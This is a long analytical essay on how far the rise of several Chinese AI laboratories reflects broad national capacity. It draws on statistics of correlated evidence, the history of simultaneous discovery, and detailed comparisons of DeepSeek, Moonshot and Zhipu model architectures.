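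The error is still common and can be large. In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (2023), Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson simulated data on 236 countries in which two quantities had no effect on each other but neighbouring countries resembled one another. An ordinary statistical analysis should find a false relationship about 5 per cent of the time, but when the resemblance was strong, it found one in up to 77 per cent of the simulations. They then reanalysed twelve published correlations between countries, and half were compatible with no relationship once they allowed for geography and shared ancestry.

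Survey statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size. If n cases have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. Five laboratories with a correlation of 0.2 would count as 2.8, and with a correlation of 0.5 as 1.7. Nobody has measured this correlation for the Chinese laboratories, and with so few of them nobody could do so reliably. The formula is still a useful corrective, because even a moderate correlation removes most of the advantage of having five cases.

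Galton's objection applies fully only to the question of whether the laboratories invented their methods separately. A laboratory that borrows a design still has to gather data, keep thousands of chips running together and find out why a training run has gone wrong. Five such laboratories provide five pieces of evidence that Chinese engineers can do this work, even if they provide only one or two that Chinese engineers can invent the design.

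### Whether varied evidence confirms more

The argument from five laboratories rests on an intuition that philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier define it as the claim that more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. For example, a blood test and a scan that agree should convince a doctor more than the same blood test done twice.

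This is often true but not always. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, modelled an instrument that is reliable with probability r. A reliable instrument is always right. An unreliable one gives a positive report with probability a, whatever the truth. For two positive reports about the same fact, two separate instruments are better than one instrument used twice only if

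1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r) > 0

If r and a are both 0.5, one positive from each of two instruments favours the reported fact by 9 to 1, while two positives from a single instrument favour it by 5 to 1, as intuition suggests. If both are 0.2, the single instrument gives stronger evidence, at about 7 to 1 compared with 5 to 1 for two instruments. At these values an unreliable instrument would seldom give two positives in a row, so the second positive is good evidence that the instrument works.

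Claveau (2013) objected in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* to treating unreliable sources as random. A biased source tends to err in the same direction every time, so its second positive report adds no evidence. When unreliable sources are modelled this way, two independent sources always support a hypothesis more strongly than two reports from the same source. But Claveau and Grenier later found that the variety-of-evidence thesis can fail again when the reports concern different consequences of a hypothesis, even if the sources are probably reliable. They concluded that it is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". Osimani and Landes add in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* that it fails for different reasons in different models, so whether varied evidence is stronger depends on what one assumes about how sources go wrong.

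Claveau's assumption is the more realistic one for the laboratories. If each laboratory is treated as an instrument for measuring Chinese capacity, one with a good shortcut consistently gives a positive reading whether or not the capacity exists. The first success through the shortcut is therefore ambiguous, and further successes through the same shortcut do little to resolve the ambiguity. Independent sources are valuable here, but separate names and owners do not guarantee that the laboratories are independent.

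Most of the evidence that these laboratories are near the frontier also comes from the same few indexes. When Artificial Analysis revised its tests in October 2026, the scores of Moonshot's and DeepSeek's models both fell. A high score on the same index by a sixth laboratory would therefore add less evidence than a different kind of success by one of the first five, such as good results on tests created after its model was trained.

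### The laboratories that fell back

The calculations above used only laboratories that succeeded, and these five attracted attention because they succeeded. There were many more attempts. *中国大模型简史03*, part of a history of Chinese models on the technology news site TMTPost, dates the "war of a hundred models" from the spring of 2023, when new models began to appear every few weeks. TRT World's *Is ChatGPT losing its edge?* reports that China's internet regulator had approved more than a hundred models by early 2024.

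In the worked example without a shared route, a laboratory fails with probability 0.4 under broad capacity and 0.8 under few beneficiaries, so each failure halves the ratio. Five successes raise the ratio to 243, and eight failures reduce it to 243/2^8, or about 0.95. Five successes in thirteen serious attempts would therefore be no evidence for broad capacity, even if every laboratory worked in isolation.

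The number of serious attempts is uncertain. A hundred approved models is far too many, because many were never meant to compete with the best American models. The six "AI tigers" are a small sample but a better one, because the label did not depend on having a near-frontier model in 2026. Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax produced one. Baichuan and 01.AI fell back, and neither was among the Chinese developers within ten points of the leader in June 2026. If StepFun also counts as a failure, which may be harsh, three successes and three failures favour broad capacity by 27/8, or 3.4 to 1. Counting StepFun as a success raises the ratio sixfold, to about 20 to 1.

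Failure may not be permanent, either. Semafor's *Chinese tech firms struggle to keep pace in AI race* (2026) reported in March that the search company Baidu was struggling to get growth from its heavy spending on AI and its quarterly profit had fallen by 42 per cent. Profit is a poor measure of a model's quality, but Baidu had also become less active as a developer. In November it published test results for a new model, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, in the same week as new releases from Alibaba and Tencent. TMTPost's *BAT新旗舰杀回第一阵营，压力来到字节这边* treated this as a return to the front rank, and noted that ByteDance had not updated its Seed 2.1 model for nearly half a year. More companies are also trying. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three large companies from other parts of the technology industry that have begun developing models, and compares them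 to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash.

The failures are also evidence against a shared route that works for almost any laboratory. If such a route gave each laboratory an 80% chance of success, five successes and eight failures would be about sixty times less likely than under either of the original explanations. Baichuan and 01.AI could presumably read the same papers and query the same American models as Zhipu and Moonshot. Even if shared routes contributed a great deal, a laboratory still needed something else to benefit from them, such as skill, money or chips.

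## Simultaneous discovery and what it says about where inventions come from

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot each announced a model trained to reason through reinforcement learning. Four weeks later, they published similar methods for reducing the computation that attention requires, within two days of each other. Such coincidences are found throughout the history of science. Sociologists call them multiples, short for multiple independent discoveries, and have argued for about a century over what they prove. The usual interpretation is that the ingredients of a discovery had become so widely available that somebody was bound to combine them.

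### The case for inevitability

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas made the classic case in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). They drew on histories of science to list 148 discoveries and inventions with two or more claimants. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Adams and Le Verrier both predicted the existence of Neptune. The steamboat had five claimants and the electric railway six. They asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted in Kelly 2010).

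Every generation has roughly the same proportion of able people. If nobody makes an invention for centuries and then several people make it within a few years, they probably succeeded because something they all needed had recently become available, not because talent had suddenly increased. Light, powerful engines, for example, appeared shortly before the aeroplane.

The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), arguing that all discoveries are in principle multiples and that the ones made only once need special explanation, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*. He thought many of these singletons were multiples that somebody had cut short by publishing first. Scientists who hurry to publish evidently believe that someone else is close behind, and Merton cited this anxiety about priority as evidence. Brooke counts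 this among his more plausible arguments.

Patent law is based on the assumption that inventors need the reward of a monopoly. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012), the law professor Mark Lemley attacks that assumption by citing surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, almost all of which had two or more independent inventors at nearly the same time. He adds that the exceptions often came from an accident or a failed experiment. Lemley argues that society gains little by granting a patent on an invention that was coming anyway, and that the United States should issue far fewer than 200,000 patents a year.

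### Were they the same, and were they independent?

According to INSEAD Knowledge, critics attacked the 1922 list for being imprecise about what counts as the same idea. Some of its entries are generous. It groups Mendel's 1865 work on heredity with the work of three botanists in 1900, although the 35-year gap suggests that the world was not ready for the idea the first time. It also groups the Wright brothers with Samuel Langley, whose full-sized aircraft never flew with a pilot in his lifetime.

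The list names nine claimants to the telescope, including Lippershey (1608), a Dutch spectacle maker, and Galileo (1609). But Galileo wrote that he had heard a report of a Dutch spyglass and had then worked out how to build one. He did real inventive work, since he had no drawing or spyglass to copy, but he already knew that the device existed, that it used lenses, and roughly what it did.

IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011) also disputes Lemley's historical accounts of Edison, the Wrights, Watt and Fleming, among others. Lemley replied in *Lemley Responds* (2011) that patent theory should start from "multiple inventors both building on and racing against each other". That is a sensible description of how technology develops, but it weakens the inference from the number of inventors, because inventors who build on each other's work are not independent,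 even if they also compete.

### How many multiples chance would produce

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested in 1963 that chance might be enough to explain simultaneous discoveries. If 1,000 blindfolded people each reach into a tree with 1,000 ripe apples and grasp one at random, some apples will have several hands on them and others none. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later developed chance models of discovery along these lines.

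If many scientists each have a small chance of finding a given idea, and the average number of finders per idea is μ, then the probability that exactly k people find it is

P(k) = μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

This is the Poisson distribution. With an average of one finder per idea, 37 per cent of ideas are never found, 37 per cent have one finder, 18 per cent have two and 6 per cent have three. So about a quarter of the ideas become multiples in a world where more than a third of them remain undiscovered. Merton had reported 264 multiples in 1961, and the model fits most of his counts rather well:

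| Finders | Merton's count | Expected by chance (μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.6 |

Inevitability would require a much higher average number of finders per idea. With an average of three, only 5 per cent of ideas would go undiscovered, but 80 per cent would be multiples, found more than once. Actual rates seem to be far lower, at least in structural biology, the field with the best records. Researchers there deposit nearly all their protein models in a shared database, usually before publication, which reveals when two teams were working on the same protein. The economists Hill and Stein found independent multiple discovery for 2.9 per cent of proteins, as Matt Clancy reports in *How common is independent discovery?* Some scientists probably abandon a project once they learn that a rival has finished, so this figure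 may be too low. But if every abandoned project counts as a hidden multiple, it is hard to say what evidence could refute Merton.

The chance model fails in the last row of the table. Eleven discoveries had six or more finders, while chance would produce about one at most. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same kind of long tail in more than 40 million journal articles. They counted papers as a multiple if they independently displaced the same earlier reference, a looser test than making the same discovery. They concluded that the pattern supports Merton's view that discoveries arise from their historical context and contradicts a simple Poisson model. The long tail probably arises because ideas don't all have the same chance of discovery, and some problems attract many researchers.

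Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries become nearly inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are focusing their attention on the problem. He also admitted that historians usually know who succeeded but not how many others tried and failed, so nobody can say how many investigators are enough. *Progression of the Inevitable* points out that proving inevitability would require running history again.

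### DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5

OpenAI's preview of o1, released on 12 September 2024, clearly drew many laboratories to work on reasoning models. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 by large-scale reinforcement learning, and published graphs in which accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning before answering. It gave a few examples of the reasoning but hid it from ordinary users, and did not disclose the training algorithm.

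Moonshot announced a mathematical reasoning model, k0-math, on 16 November. DeepSeek followed with a preview of R1 four days later, Alibaba with a preview of its QwQ model at the end of the month, and Google with an experimental reasoning model on 19 December. Four companies in two countries had responded within fourteen weeks. On 20 January, DeepSeek released the full R1 and Moonshot released k1.5, both with detailed papers.

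The two training methods are similar. In both, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, and the training program compares each solution's score with the group's average. If a correct solution scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 out of 16 are correct, the average is 0.25. Moonshot's method then strengthens the correct solutions in proportion to 0.75 and weakens the wrong ones in proportion to 0.25. DeepSeek's method, called GRPO, also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which changes these figures to about 1.73 and 0.58. Both methods omit the second network that this kind of training had normally used to estimate how well an unfinished solution was going.

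Both companies also did without process reward models, which grade every step of a solution, and tree search, in which a program explores many possible continuations, as chess programs do. Many outsiders had suspected that o1 relied on these techniques. DeepSeek described its attempts at both as unsuccessful, and Moonshot presented their absence as a strength of its simpler approach.

The two labs' methods also differed substantially. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero from its base model using reinforcement learning alone, without showing it worked solutions. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, DeepSeek started R1 on a few thousand worked examples, and R1 reached 79.8 per cent. Moonshot also started k1.5 on worked examples, and the model reached 77.5 per cent. Moonshot trained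 it on images as well as text, penalised needlessly long answers, and saved half-finished solutions so that a few very long ones would not hold up a whole round of training. DeepSeek published R1's weights, while Moonshot kept k1.5's private.

The same-day release proves little, since companies choose their release dates and the Chinese New Year holiday was nine days away. The agreement on method is more interesting because OpenAI had not revealed the method. One explanation is that competent teams tend to find this solution because it suits the problem. Another is that the two teams had read the same papers. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, eleven months before k1.5, and the underlying idea of comparing a score with an average is decades older. Moonshot derived its formula by a different route, but it knew about DeepSeek's.

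### Knowing that something can be done

OpenAI's announcement of o1 may have helped competitors a great deal by showing that long-chain reasoning worked, even though it didn't explain how to build it. Before then, the head of a laboratory who gave the idea a 10 per cent chance of working might have assigned only a few people to it. Once o1 was announced, the only doubt was whether their own team could make it work. A team whose first attempt produced nothing could conclude that it had made a mistake and try again, where earlier it might have given up on the idea.

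An informal experiment by the psychologist and computer scientist Herbert Simon shows how much a well-posed problem can help (Simonton, 2004, *Creativity in Science*). Over lunch, Simon told eight mathematically skilled colleagues that he had data which followed a straight line at small values and an exponential curve at large ones, and asked for a smooth formula to cover the whole range. Five of them found one within minutes. It was Max Planck's law of black-body radiation, part of the work that earned Planck a Nobel Prize.

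Simon took this as a sign that discovery is ordinary problem solving. It is at least as good a sign that the hard part had already been done. His colleagues had clean data, a clear question and a strong hint that an answer existed, and they did not have to explain what the formula meant physically. Some may also have partly remembered the formula from a physics course.

DeepSeek and Moonshot had less help than that, since OpenAI released o1 without a formula or training data. Their position was closer to Galileo's. R1 and k1.5 are good evidence that both companies could turn a public demonstration into a working system in about four months, but much weaker evidence that either would have gone in this direction then without the demonstration.

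### Two sparse-attention papers

The second pair had no single trigger like o1. DeepSeek's paper on Native Sparse Attention (NSA) dates from 16 February 2025, and Moonshot's on Mixture of Block Attention (MoBA) from 18 February. Both aim to reduce the computation that standard attention needs for long texts. The problem had become more pressing because reasoning models produce such long outputs.

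Both methods divide the earlier text into blocks. For each new token, the model gives every block a rough relevance score, picks the highest-scoring blocks and processes only those in detail. Both companies also used this selection during training, whereas many earlier methods added selection only after training.

MoBA is the simpler design. It represents each block by the average of its tokens' keys, the vectors that attention uses for matching, and adds no new weights, so engineers can convert an existing model and switch it between full and sparse attention. NSA learns how to summarise the blocks and has three parts: the summaries themselves, up to 16 selected blocks of 64 tokens, and the latest 512 tokens. Learned weights set how much each part contributes. DeepSeek pre-trained a 27-billion-parameter model with NSA from the start and reported that it generated text up to 11.6 times as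 fast with 64,000 tokens of context. Moonshot reported that MoBA processed a million tokens of input 6.5 times as fast and was already handling long requests to Kimi.

Two days is too little time for one company to copy the other's paper and run such experiments. A company with a finished manuscript has a reason to publish as soon as a rival does, so the close dates are better evidence of competition than of when either team had the idea. Parts of the idea were already public. OpenAI researchers published a sparse version of attention in 2019. In June 2024, researchers at MIT and other institutions published Quest, which picked out relevant blocks for each new token, but only in models that had already been trained. Moonshot acknowledged that Quest could be seen as a variant of MoBA with smaller blocks and a different way of summarizing them. Both companies took the same next step from this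 published work, and their later attention designs diverged.

### Common ingredients and domestic ones

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that everyone who succeeded had access to the necessary ingredients, but it leaves open where those ingredients came from. The steamboat had claimants in France, Scotland and the United States. Robert Fulton's successful American boat of 1807 ran on an engine he had bought from Boulton and Watt in Birmingham, England. The many claimants show that an American could get a good steam engine, but not whether America could make one.

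DeepSeek and Moonshot also used foreign ingredients. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and wrote the software for NSA in Triton, a programming language from OpenAI. Moonshot ran its million-token tests of MoBA on a version of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1. The companies developed other ingredients themselves, including DeepSeek's base model and GRPO.

Neither coincidence can rule out less visible help, such as training on answers from the same American model or engineers comparing notes.

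## DeepSeek's published designs in other laboratories' models

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, half a year after it and DeepSeek had announced their reasoning models on the same day. This time Moonshot deliberately followed DeepSeek's work. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report, describes the model's architecture as similar to that of DeepSeek-V3, the base model of R1. DeepSeek had published V3's design in December 2024. Zhipu has since adopted even more of DeepSeek's designs. Of the four explanations for the laboratories' rise, open diffusion is the easiest to document, because companies often state in their reports what they took and from whom.

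Other laboratories have adopted four of DeepSeek's designs: latent attention, fine-grained experts, sparse attention and constrained hyper-connections. Most of them make a model cheaper to train or run.

### Latent attention

A model generates one token at a time, and it uses the earlier tokens to produce each new one. Attention does this with many "heads" working in parallel. For every earlier token, each head needs a key, which it uses for matching, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. The program stores these keys and values in memory, in the key-value cache, to avoid recomputing them at every step. With long texts, the cache can get too large for the chips' memory.

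DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads in each layer, with keys and values of 128 numbers each. Ordinary attention would therefore store

128 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 numbers

per token in each layer. V3 has 61 layers, so at two bytes per number, a text of 128,000 tokens would need about 512 gigabytes. That would fill more than six of the 80-gigabyte Nvidia chips on which DeepSeek trained the model.

Grouped-query attention, an older method, saves memory by letting several heads share the same keys and values. But *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that it performs worse than ordinary attention.

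DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, introduced with V2 in 2024, stores a compressed vector instead. In V3, each token enters the layer as a vector h of 7,168 numbers. The model multiplies h by a learned matrix to get a vector c of only 512 numbers, and stores c. Two other learned matrices can recover the keys and values for all 128 heads:

c = W₁h, keys = W₂c, values = W₃c

Training adjusts these matrices along with the rest of the model, so the model learns a compression that keeps the information its heads use. It also stores a separate key of 64 numbers, shared by all the heads, that encodes the token's position. The total is 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per layer, a 57th of what ordinary attention would store, which reduces the 512 gigabytes to about 9. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that performance remains comparable to that of ordinary attention.

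### Fine-grained experts

Earlier mixture-of-experts models had fairly large experts. DeepSeek uses many small ones, so that each can specialise more narrowly. In V3, most layers have 256 experts, and the router picks eight for each token. A layer with 64 experts, each four times as large, would have the same number of parameters and need the same computation if the router picked two. But there are only 2,016 ways to choose two experts from 64, compared with about 400 trillion ways to choose eight from 256.

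V3 also has one shared expert per layer that works on every token. It can learn what all tokens need, so the other experts don't each have to. If u is the token's vector, S the shared expert and E₁ to E₈ the chosen experts, the layer's output is

u + S(u) + g₁E₁(u) + … + g₈E₈(u)

The weights g add up to 1 and depend on how well each expert's profile matches the token.

A router can keep choosing the same few experts, which leaves others almost untrained and some chips idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small bias to each expert's matching score when the router chooses. After every training step, the program lowers the bias by 0.001 for overloaded experts and raises it by 0.001 for underused ones. In a trial with a 229-billion-parameter model, this raised the score on HumanEval, a programming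 test, from 40.2 to 46.3, but lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about a point.

### Sparse attention

Latent attention shrinks the cache, but the model still reads every earlier token. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which first appeared in an experimental version of V3.2 in September 2025, adds a small component called an indexer to choose which tokens are worth reading. DeepSeek's Native Sparse Attention had selected whole blocks of text, whereas the indexer selects individual tokens. For the current token t and each earlier token s, it computes

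I(t, s) = Σⱼ w(t, j) × max(0, q(t, j) · k(s))

Here q and k are short vectors that only the indexer uses, and w sets the weight of each indexer head. The model then attends only to the highest-scoring tokens. *LongStraw* (2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 has 32 index heads and selects at most 2,048 tokens.

That is 1.6 per cent of a text of 128,000 tokens. The reduction in computation is much smaller than this percentage suggests, probably because the indexer still has to score every earlier token. Zhipu estimates that sparse attention cuts attention computation on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Zhipu reduced computation somewhat further in GLM-5.2, where only 21 layers compute an index and the other 57 reuse a nearby layer's selection.

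### Constrained hyper-connections

In an ordinary model, each layer adds its output to a running vector that passes through the whole model. This simple addition, the residual connection, lets information travel through many layers intact. In 2024, researchers at ByteDance proposed hyper-connections, which replace the single vector with several parallel streams and let the model learn how to mix them. In the notation of DeepSeek's report on its V4 models, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each layer F updates the streams X as

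X_next = BX + C F(AX)

Matrix A combines the streams into the layer's input, C distributes the output among them, and B mixes the old streams with one another. B causes problems because its effects accumulate from layer to layer. If every layer's B amplified the streams by 5 per cent, 60 layers would amplify them by a factor of about 19. DeepSeek's *mHC* (2025) reports that unconstrained hyper-connections make training severely unstable.

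DeepSeek fixed this problem in another Chinese company's idea by allowing only matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each add up to 1. If two streams hold the values 10 and 2, and each keeps 0.9 of its own value and takes 0.1 of the other's, the new values are 9.2 and 2.8, and the total is still 12. Multiplying such matrices together always gives another matrix of the same kind, so the number of layers no longer matters. The program gets B into this form by rescaling its rows and columns in turn, and *mHC-SSM* (2026) reports that DeepSeek found 20 rounds sufficient in practice.

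### What Moonshot kept and changed

Kimi K2 has the same number of layers as V3, the same vector length, experts of the same size and the same kind of latent attention. It also uses one shared expert and eight others for each token.

For K2, Moonshot increased the number of experts from DeepSeek's 256 to 384. In its small-scale experiments, models learned better with more experts, even when the number working on each token stayed the same. Based on those results, Moonshot estimated that using 8 of 384 experts would take about 13 per cent less training computation than using 8 of 256 to reach the same prediction loss. Moonshot also halved the number of attention heads to 64. Keeping 128 would have lowered the loss by 0.5 to 1.2 per cent, but running the model with 128,000 tokens of context would have required 83 per cent more computation. Moonshot decided that the improvement didn't justify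 the extra computation, because it wanted K2 for agentic tasks, which involve long contexts.

These changes make it unlikely that Moonshot simply continued training DeepSeek's V3, whose weights are public. Those weights don't fit a model with 384 experts and 64 attention heads, so Moonshot would have had to rebuild much of V3 to use them.

Latent attention also gave Moonshot a problem that DeepSeek didn't have to solve. DeepSeek trained V3 with AdamW, a standard optimiser (the procedure that turns measured errors into changes to the weights). Moonshot used a newer optimiser, Muon, which helps a model learn more from the same amount of text. In a trial run with Muon, the matching scores inside attention quickly rose above 1,000, which can ruin training. One common remedy needs the full keys, which a model with latent attention doesn't compute in normal use. Moonshot therefore devised its own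 remedy, which shrinks the responsible weights whenever a score exceeds 100. It reports that K2's training then ran without any sudden jumps in the penalty.

Moonshot may also have been lucky. According to *Dion3* (2026), a paper on optimisers, the training software of the time happened to divide its data in a way that suited Muon. The fine-grained experts also helped by keeping most of the matrices small.

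### Zhipu's trials

Zhipu's GLM-4.5, from July 2025, had neither latent nor sparse attention. GLM-5, from February 2026, has both. Zhipu reports in *GLM-5* (2026) that latent attention at first did worse than grouped-query attention, scoring 48.9 instead of 53.3 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Zhipu then changed its optimizer, Muon, to treat each attention head's weights separately, which raised the score to 51.8. Zhipu calls this a match, though the BBH score was still 1.5 points lower than with grouped-query attention.

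Zhipu also used a third fewer attention heads than DeepSeek and made each one larger. DeepSeek had chosen its number of heads to suit Nvidia's H800 chip, and Zhipu considered that number a poor choice for other hardware.

Zhipu found that 20 billion tokens of training were enough to adapt GLM-5 to DeepSeek's sparse attention, about a 47th of the 943.7 billion DeepSeek had used for V3.2. On four long-text tests, the sparse version of GLM-5 did better than the original on two, worse on one and equally well on one. DeepSeek may have used more tokens than it needed, but the difference gives a rough idea of how much training a follower can save on one component.

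Zhipu had tested several alternatives to DeepSeek's sparse attention. In a 9-billion-parameter model, it alternated full attention with layers that read only nearby text, and the score on a 128,000-token test fell from 75 to 45. With a form of linear attention, the score fell to 64. When Zhipu added DeepSeek's sparse attention to another small model, the score on the same test fell by only 0.35 points. Zhipu was therefore able to test such designs itself and had its own evidence for choosing DeepSeek's.

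### Borrowing in several directions

Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash, from the summer of 2026, combines designs by two rivals, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Raschka, in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, found that 34 of its 45 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, Moonshot's form of linear attention, which keeps a running state of fixed size instead of a growing cache. The other 11 use DeepSeek's latent and sparse attention. The model also has four-stream hyper-connections, as in DeepSeek-V4.

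Zhipu's page about the model, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, names the hyper-connections but calls the other component just linear attention, without crediting Moonshot. A guide from the developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, confirms Raschka's identification (vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Flash*). Zhipu's own addition merges four of the indexer's keys into one. Zhipu calculates that the whole design needs a third of GLM-5.3's computation for attention and less than a quarter of its cache.

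Moonshot also combines its own work with DeepSeek's. Kimi K3 has 69 layers of Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of DeepSeek's latent attention (LMSYS, *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3*, 2026). Each latent layer stores 512 numbers per token, so a million tokens of context take only about 25 gigabytes (*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, 2026). In Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, Moonshot replaced those 24 layers with a version of DeepSeek Sparse Attention (Raschka, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 2026), making its combination much the same as Zhipu's.

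This makes the common cause harder to identify. In 2025 DeepSeek was the obvious source, but by late 2026 the laboratories were using a shared set of designs to which several of them had contributed.

### Laboratories that declined

MiniMax instead mixed full attention with a form of linear attention in MiniMax-Text-01, released in January 2025. The mixed design seemed as good as full attention throughout on the tests of the time, but at a larger scale it had "clear deficits" in reasoning that connects several facts, according to MiniMax's *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (2025). The company returned to full attention for M2 in October 2025.

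MiniMax also considered the software for linear and sparse attention too immature. It had tried converting a model so that part of its attention covered only nearby text, and performance got noticeably worse as texts became longer. Zhipu's comparison, published a few months later, showed the same weakness.

MiniMax rejected only part of the DeepSeek design. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the M2 models use grouped-query attention, but they also have 256 fine-grained experts and score them with the same kind of function as V3. Before M3 came out, VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reported that MiniMax had since reconsidered sparse attention.

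Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 Pro also does not use latent attention. Raschka notes that it uses grouped-query attention and layers that attend only to nearby text. Alibaba's Qwen3 is closer to DeepSeek's designs. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) places Qwen3 in the same design family as V3 and Kimi K2, though the three models differ in their use of a shared expert and in how they balance load across experts.

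MiniMax and Xiaomi did not adopt DeepSeek's latent attention, and both were within ten points of the leader on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, so a laboratory can evidently get that far without it. The importance of fine-grained experts is harder to judge because so many of the strong Chinese models use them that few are left for comparison.

### How much a published design supplies

A published design doesn't include the training data, the chips or a finished training run. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for pre-training, counted in single arithmetic operations, at six times the number of parameters used per token times the number of training tokens. Applied to the companies' own figures, it gives:

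| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |

Moonshot needed nearly as much computation to train K2 as DeepSeek had needed for V3, and Zhipu needed about twice as much for GLM-5. Both also had to supply their own training text. Moonshot prepared most of K2's data with methods from k1.5, and Zhipu extended the methods it had used for GLM-4.5.

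A laboratory that adopts another's published design can skip some of the research. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at 2.788 million chip hours, or $5.6 million if chips rent for $2 per hour. It stressed that this excluded its earlier research and its experiments with architectures, algorithms and data, for which it gave no figure. Moonshot and Zhipu avoided part of that expense, but their trials with Muon, attention heads and long texts show that they had to redo some of the work.

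In Moonshot's experiments, choosing one expert in 48 rather than one in 8 reduced the computation needed for the same result by a factor of 1.69. Savings of this size from several design choices multiply, which matters a great deal to a company short of chips. But open designs don't explain why strong laboratories are concentrated in China, since developers elsewhere can use them too. SK Telecom in South Korea, for example, used DeepSeek's indexer (*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026)).

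### Before and after V3

Alibaba had a strong model before V3 came out in December 2024, so V3's design can't be what made the laboratory capable. In its V3 report, DeepSeek described Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, from September 2024, as the leading Chinese open model. V3's base model beat it by only 87.1 to 85.0 on MMLU, though by a wider 65.2 to 53.0 on HumanEval. Qwen2.5 72B didn't use a mixture of experts, so its strength can't have come from DeepSeek's version of that technique.

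Moonshot announced k1.5 less than four weeks after the V3 report appeared, which is too soon to have pre-trained a large model on the new design. MiniMax-Text-01, which also came out that January, used a different kind of attention. Zhipu, which had been developing its GLM models since 2021, released its first flagship with latent attention fourteen months after the V3 report.

Latent attention and fine-grained experts had been public since DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024. V3 mainly added proof that they worked in a model nearly three times as large. Moonshot could therefore have used them in k1.5, but outsiders can't check because Moonshot never published the model's weights. Still, all four companies were building language models before V2, so DeepSeek's designs cannot have got them started, though they did give the companies a way to improve their models.

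Newer laboratories, by contrast, could start from a design that DeepSeek had already tested at full scale. In the passage that Willison quoted, Lambert did not specify which companies had begun only after DeepSeek's success, but he mentioned Meituan, a food-delivery company, as one that might soon become well known. LongCat-Flash, Meituan's first open-weight model, came out about eight months after V3 and also uses latent attention. The open models that such companies caught up with in about six months included DeepSeek's own.

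## What each laboratory designed for itself

While newer companies were starting from DeepSeek's published designs, the older laboratories had begun to diverge from one another. In September and October 2025, Alibaba and Moonshot released models that used linear attention in most layers, DeepSeek introduced its sparse attention, and MiniMax went back to ordinary full attention. The laboratories also adopted different formulas for reinforcement learning.

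These choices are useful evidence because the laboratories could hardly have got them through distillation. The text a customer gets from Claude doesn't reveal how the model's attention works or which optimiser Anthropic used. In 2024, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini used specially designed queries to recover the length of the internal vectors in some OpenAI models and the complete final layer of two small ones, but they got no further. A stolen trade secret could reveal a design, but most of the designs below build on earlier public work, so theft isn't needed to explain them.

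### The gated delta rule in Qwen

Ordinary attention stores a key and a value for every earlier token. Linear attention stores only one matrix S per head, whose size never changes. When a token with key k and value v arrives, the model adds their product to the matrix, and a later query q reads it:

S_t = S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ,  output = S_tᵀ q_t

Each new token therefore takes as much computation at the start of a book as at the end. The drawback is that the matrix stores everything mixed together. If each key has 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can be fully distinct from one another, so in a text of more than 128 tokens, a query for one token also retrieves parts of others.

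The delta rule reduces the mixing. Before writing, the model looks up what the matrix already returns for the new key, and then writes only the correction. Gated DeltaNet, which Songlin Yang, Jan Kautz and Ali Hatamizadeh published in December 2024, adds forgetting:

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix. The number β_t, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old entry the new one replaces. The number α_t, also between 0 and 1, shrinks the whole matrix so that older entries fade. The model computes both numbers for each token.

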